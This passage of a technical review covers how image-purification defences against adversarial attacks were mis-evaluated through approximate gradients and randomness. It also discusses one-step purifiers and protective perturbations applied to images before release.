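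In an appendix that corrects the results, Zhang and colleagues report that an attack that uses no gradients reduced the accuracy of CLIPure-Cos to between 3% and 4%, about the same as CLIP with no defence. They explain that the purifier had little effect. Every step is perpendicular to the current vector and far too long, so the vector swings past the target and then back. In two dimensions, a vector that starts 60 degrees from the target moves to 28 degrees on the other side, then back to 58, and after ten steps it is still 53 degrees away. The purifier's small effect also explains why it didn't harm accuracy on unperturbed images.

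The other version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model and originally scored 88.0%. It kept 74.6% under the gradient-free attack, but only 0.1% under an attack using an approximate gradient. A table in the same appendix still gives 94.6% for that kind of attack, presumably from before the correction. A gradient-free attack can therefore expose masking, but a defence that survives one may still not be robust.

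CLIPure-Diff had seemed more robust at 4/255 than at 2/255 on a dataset of car photographs, a warning sign that the researchers first attributed to randomness.

### Randomness in the measurement

Most purifiers are random, so the same image can be classified correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Du and colleagues ran the same attack on DiffPure three times with the same 60 images. With one purification run per image, accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 runs per image, it was between 55% and 58%.

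Using more runs also changes what the tester measures. A majority vote over 50 runs is right about 90% of the time if a single run is right 60% of the time, but less than 10% of the time if a single run is right 40% of the time. Averaging can therefore raise or lower the measured accuracy. It raised DiffPure's accuracy from 70.0% to 77.7% under an l2 attack, but lowered it from 43.5% to 41.8% under the l-infinity attack.

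Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. Suppose a purification defence misclassifies an unperturbed image in 5% of runs. If a tester makes 100 attempts and counts a single wrong answer as a success, an attack that changes nothing will be counted as successful 99% of the time. According to Du and colleagues, earlier evaluations often stopped at the first wrong answer. DiffAttack's designers had reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure, but when Du and colleagues purified the attack's final images again, accuracy was 55.5% with one run and 61.6% with 50.

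*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) removes this problem by making the purifier deterministic. The purifier searches near the input for an image that a denoising model can reconstruct well after noise is added, and it uses the same noise every time. Hoang and colleagues report that it is more robust than earlier purifiers when the attacker knows this noise. The tester no longer has to average over runs but still has to differentiate through the steps of the search, which involves second derivatives because the steps follow gradients.

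### Which cause the recent evidence supports

An evaluation of a purifier can therefore be weak because the true gradient has vanished or exploded, because the tester used an approximate gradient to save memory, or because of randomness. Recent results mostly point to approximate gradients as the cause.

Checkpointing saves memory but can't repair a gradient that has vanished or exploded. Du and colleagues' attack used the product of 1,500 Jacobians when it reduced the energy-based purifier to 6.1%, so that product must still have contained useful information. The same is true of the product over DiffPure's 100 steps. The attack's sign rule, which ignores the gradient's length, probably helped. CLIPure-Cos fits the same pattern, although the approximation there was accidental and the purifier had only ten steps.

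Randomness had a smaller effect than the source of the gradient in most of these comparisons. It changed accuracy by up to about 15 percentage points, compared with up to 50 for the source of the gradient. It also made some attacks look stronger than they were, so it can't be the main reason purifiers looked robust.

Vanishing and exploding gradients may still affect other purifiers. Räber and colleagues attribute most of the apparent robustness of repeated compression to gradient masking, because attacks through fewer rounds lowered its accuracy considerably. DiffPure's measured accuracy of 41.8% may also be too high, because it is an upper bound from one family of attacks, and the full gradient could be correct but uninformative for some images, as in the one-dimensional example.

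### Purifiers that take one step

A purifier can avoid the long computation by taking a single step. In 2025, Lei and others proposed one that uses consistency distillation, which trains a network to go directly from a noisy image to the result that many denoising steps would produce.

A tester can differentiate through a one-step purifier without special memory techniques, and has time to test many more images. Räber and colleagues report that CRDR, which compresses and decompresses an image once, processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while a diffusion purifier takes more than an hour. They could therefore use all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for many of their tests, whereas Du and colleagues needed nine days per experiment to attack DiffPure on 510 small images.

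A purifier that works in a single pass is not necessarily robust. All the purifiers in the compression table work this way, and the best attack left most of them with less than 10% accuracy. CRDR's accuracy was 24% after ten attack steps, but in a longer test on 5,000 images it fell to 9% after 100 steps and 6% after 400. Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR's realism provides some genuine robustness, since the high-realism version kept 19% accuracy at 4/255 after 400 steps, while the low-realism version kept only 8%. But adding CRDR to eleven already robust classifiers made all of them less accurate under attack.

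One step doesn't guarantee a usable gradient either, as Hyperprior shows. Distillation removes the memory problem and the rounding errors of a long product, but it could preserve the masking. In the one-dimensional example, a network that perfectly imitated the whole purifier would return almost exactly 1 for every input near 0.5, so it would be just as flat there as the original.

### Perturbing an image before its release

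In some defences, the owner of an image perturbs it slightly before it is published, so that later attacks are less likely to fool a classifier. In the earlier linear example, with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), x was 2 away from the boundary. Moving x by 0.5 along w increases the distance to 2.5, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation.

The owner usually doesn't know which classifier will process the image, so the perturbation has to work on models it wasn't made for. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) compute the perturbation on a stand-in model in two passes. The first pass changes the image to make the stand-in more confident of the right class. The second finds the direction in which an attack would push the image and moves it the opposite way. Both passes average the gradient over several noisy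 copies of the image.

Wang and colleagues report that these two passes work as well as or better than methods that use 100 passes. Across 11 models and seven attacks, accuracy under attack was 5% higher than with the best earlier method, and protecting an ImageNet image took 0.26 seconds. They found that many passes of the first kind fit the image too closely to the stand-in, which could explain why fewer passes transfer better. But their method also averages gradients and combines two kinds of pass, so the improvement may not come only from using fewer passes.

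The protection covers only images that the owner has treated, and it doesn't work for classifiers that have no robustness of their own. An attacker who knows the stand-in model and the size of the perturbation can also partly undo the protection. Even then, accuracy under attack was 2.2% higher than without it.

Yang and colleagues study protective perturbations meant to stop people from training an image generator on someone's photographs or artwork. Purification can remove this protection before training starts. Differentiating through the whole purifier would again require an extremely deep computation, so they instead design the perturbation to disrupt the purifier's predictions at individual denoising steps. In their tests, the perturbation was less visible than those from earlier methods and distorted the generator's output more, even after purification.
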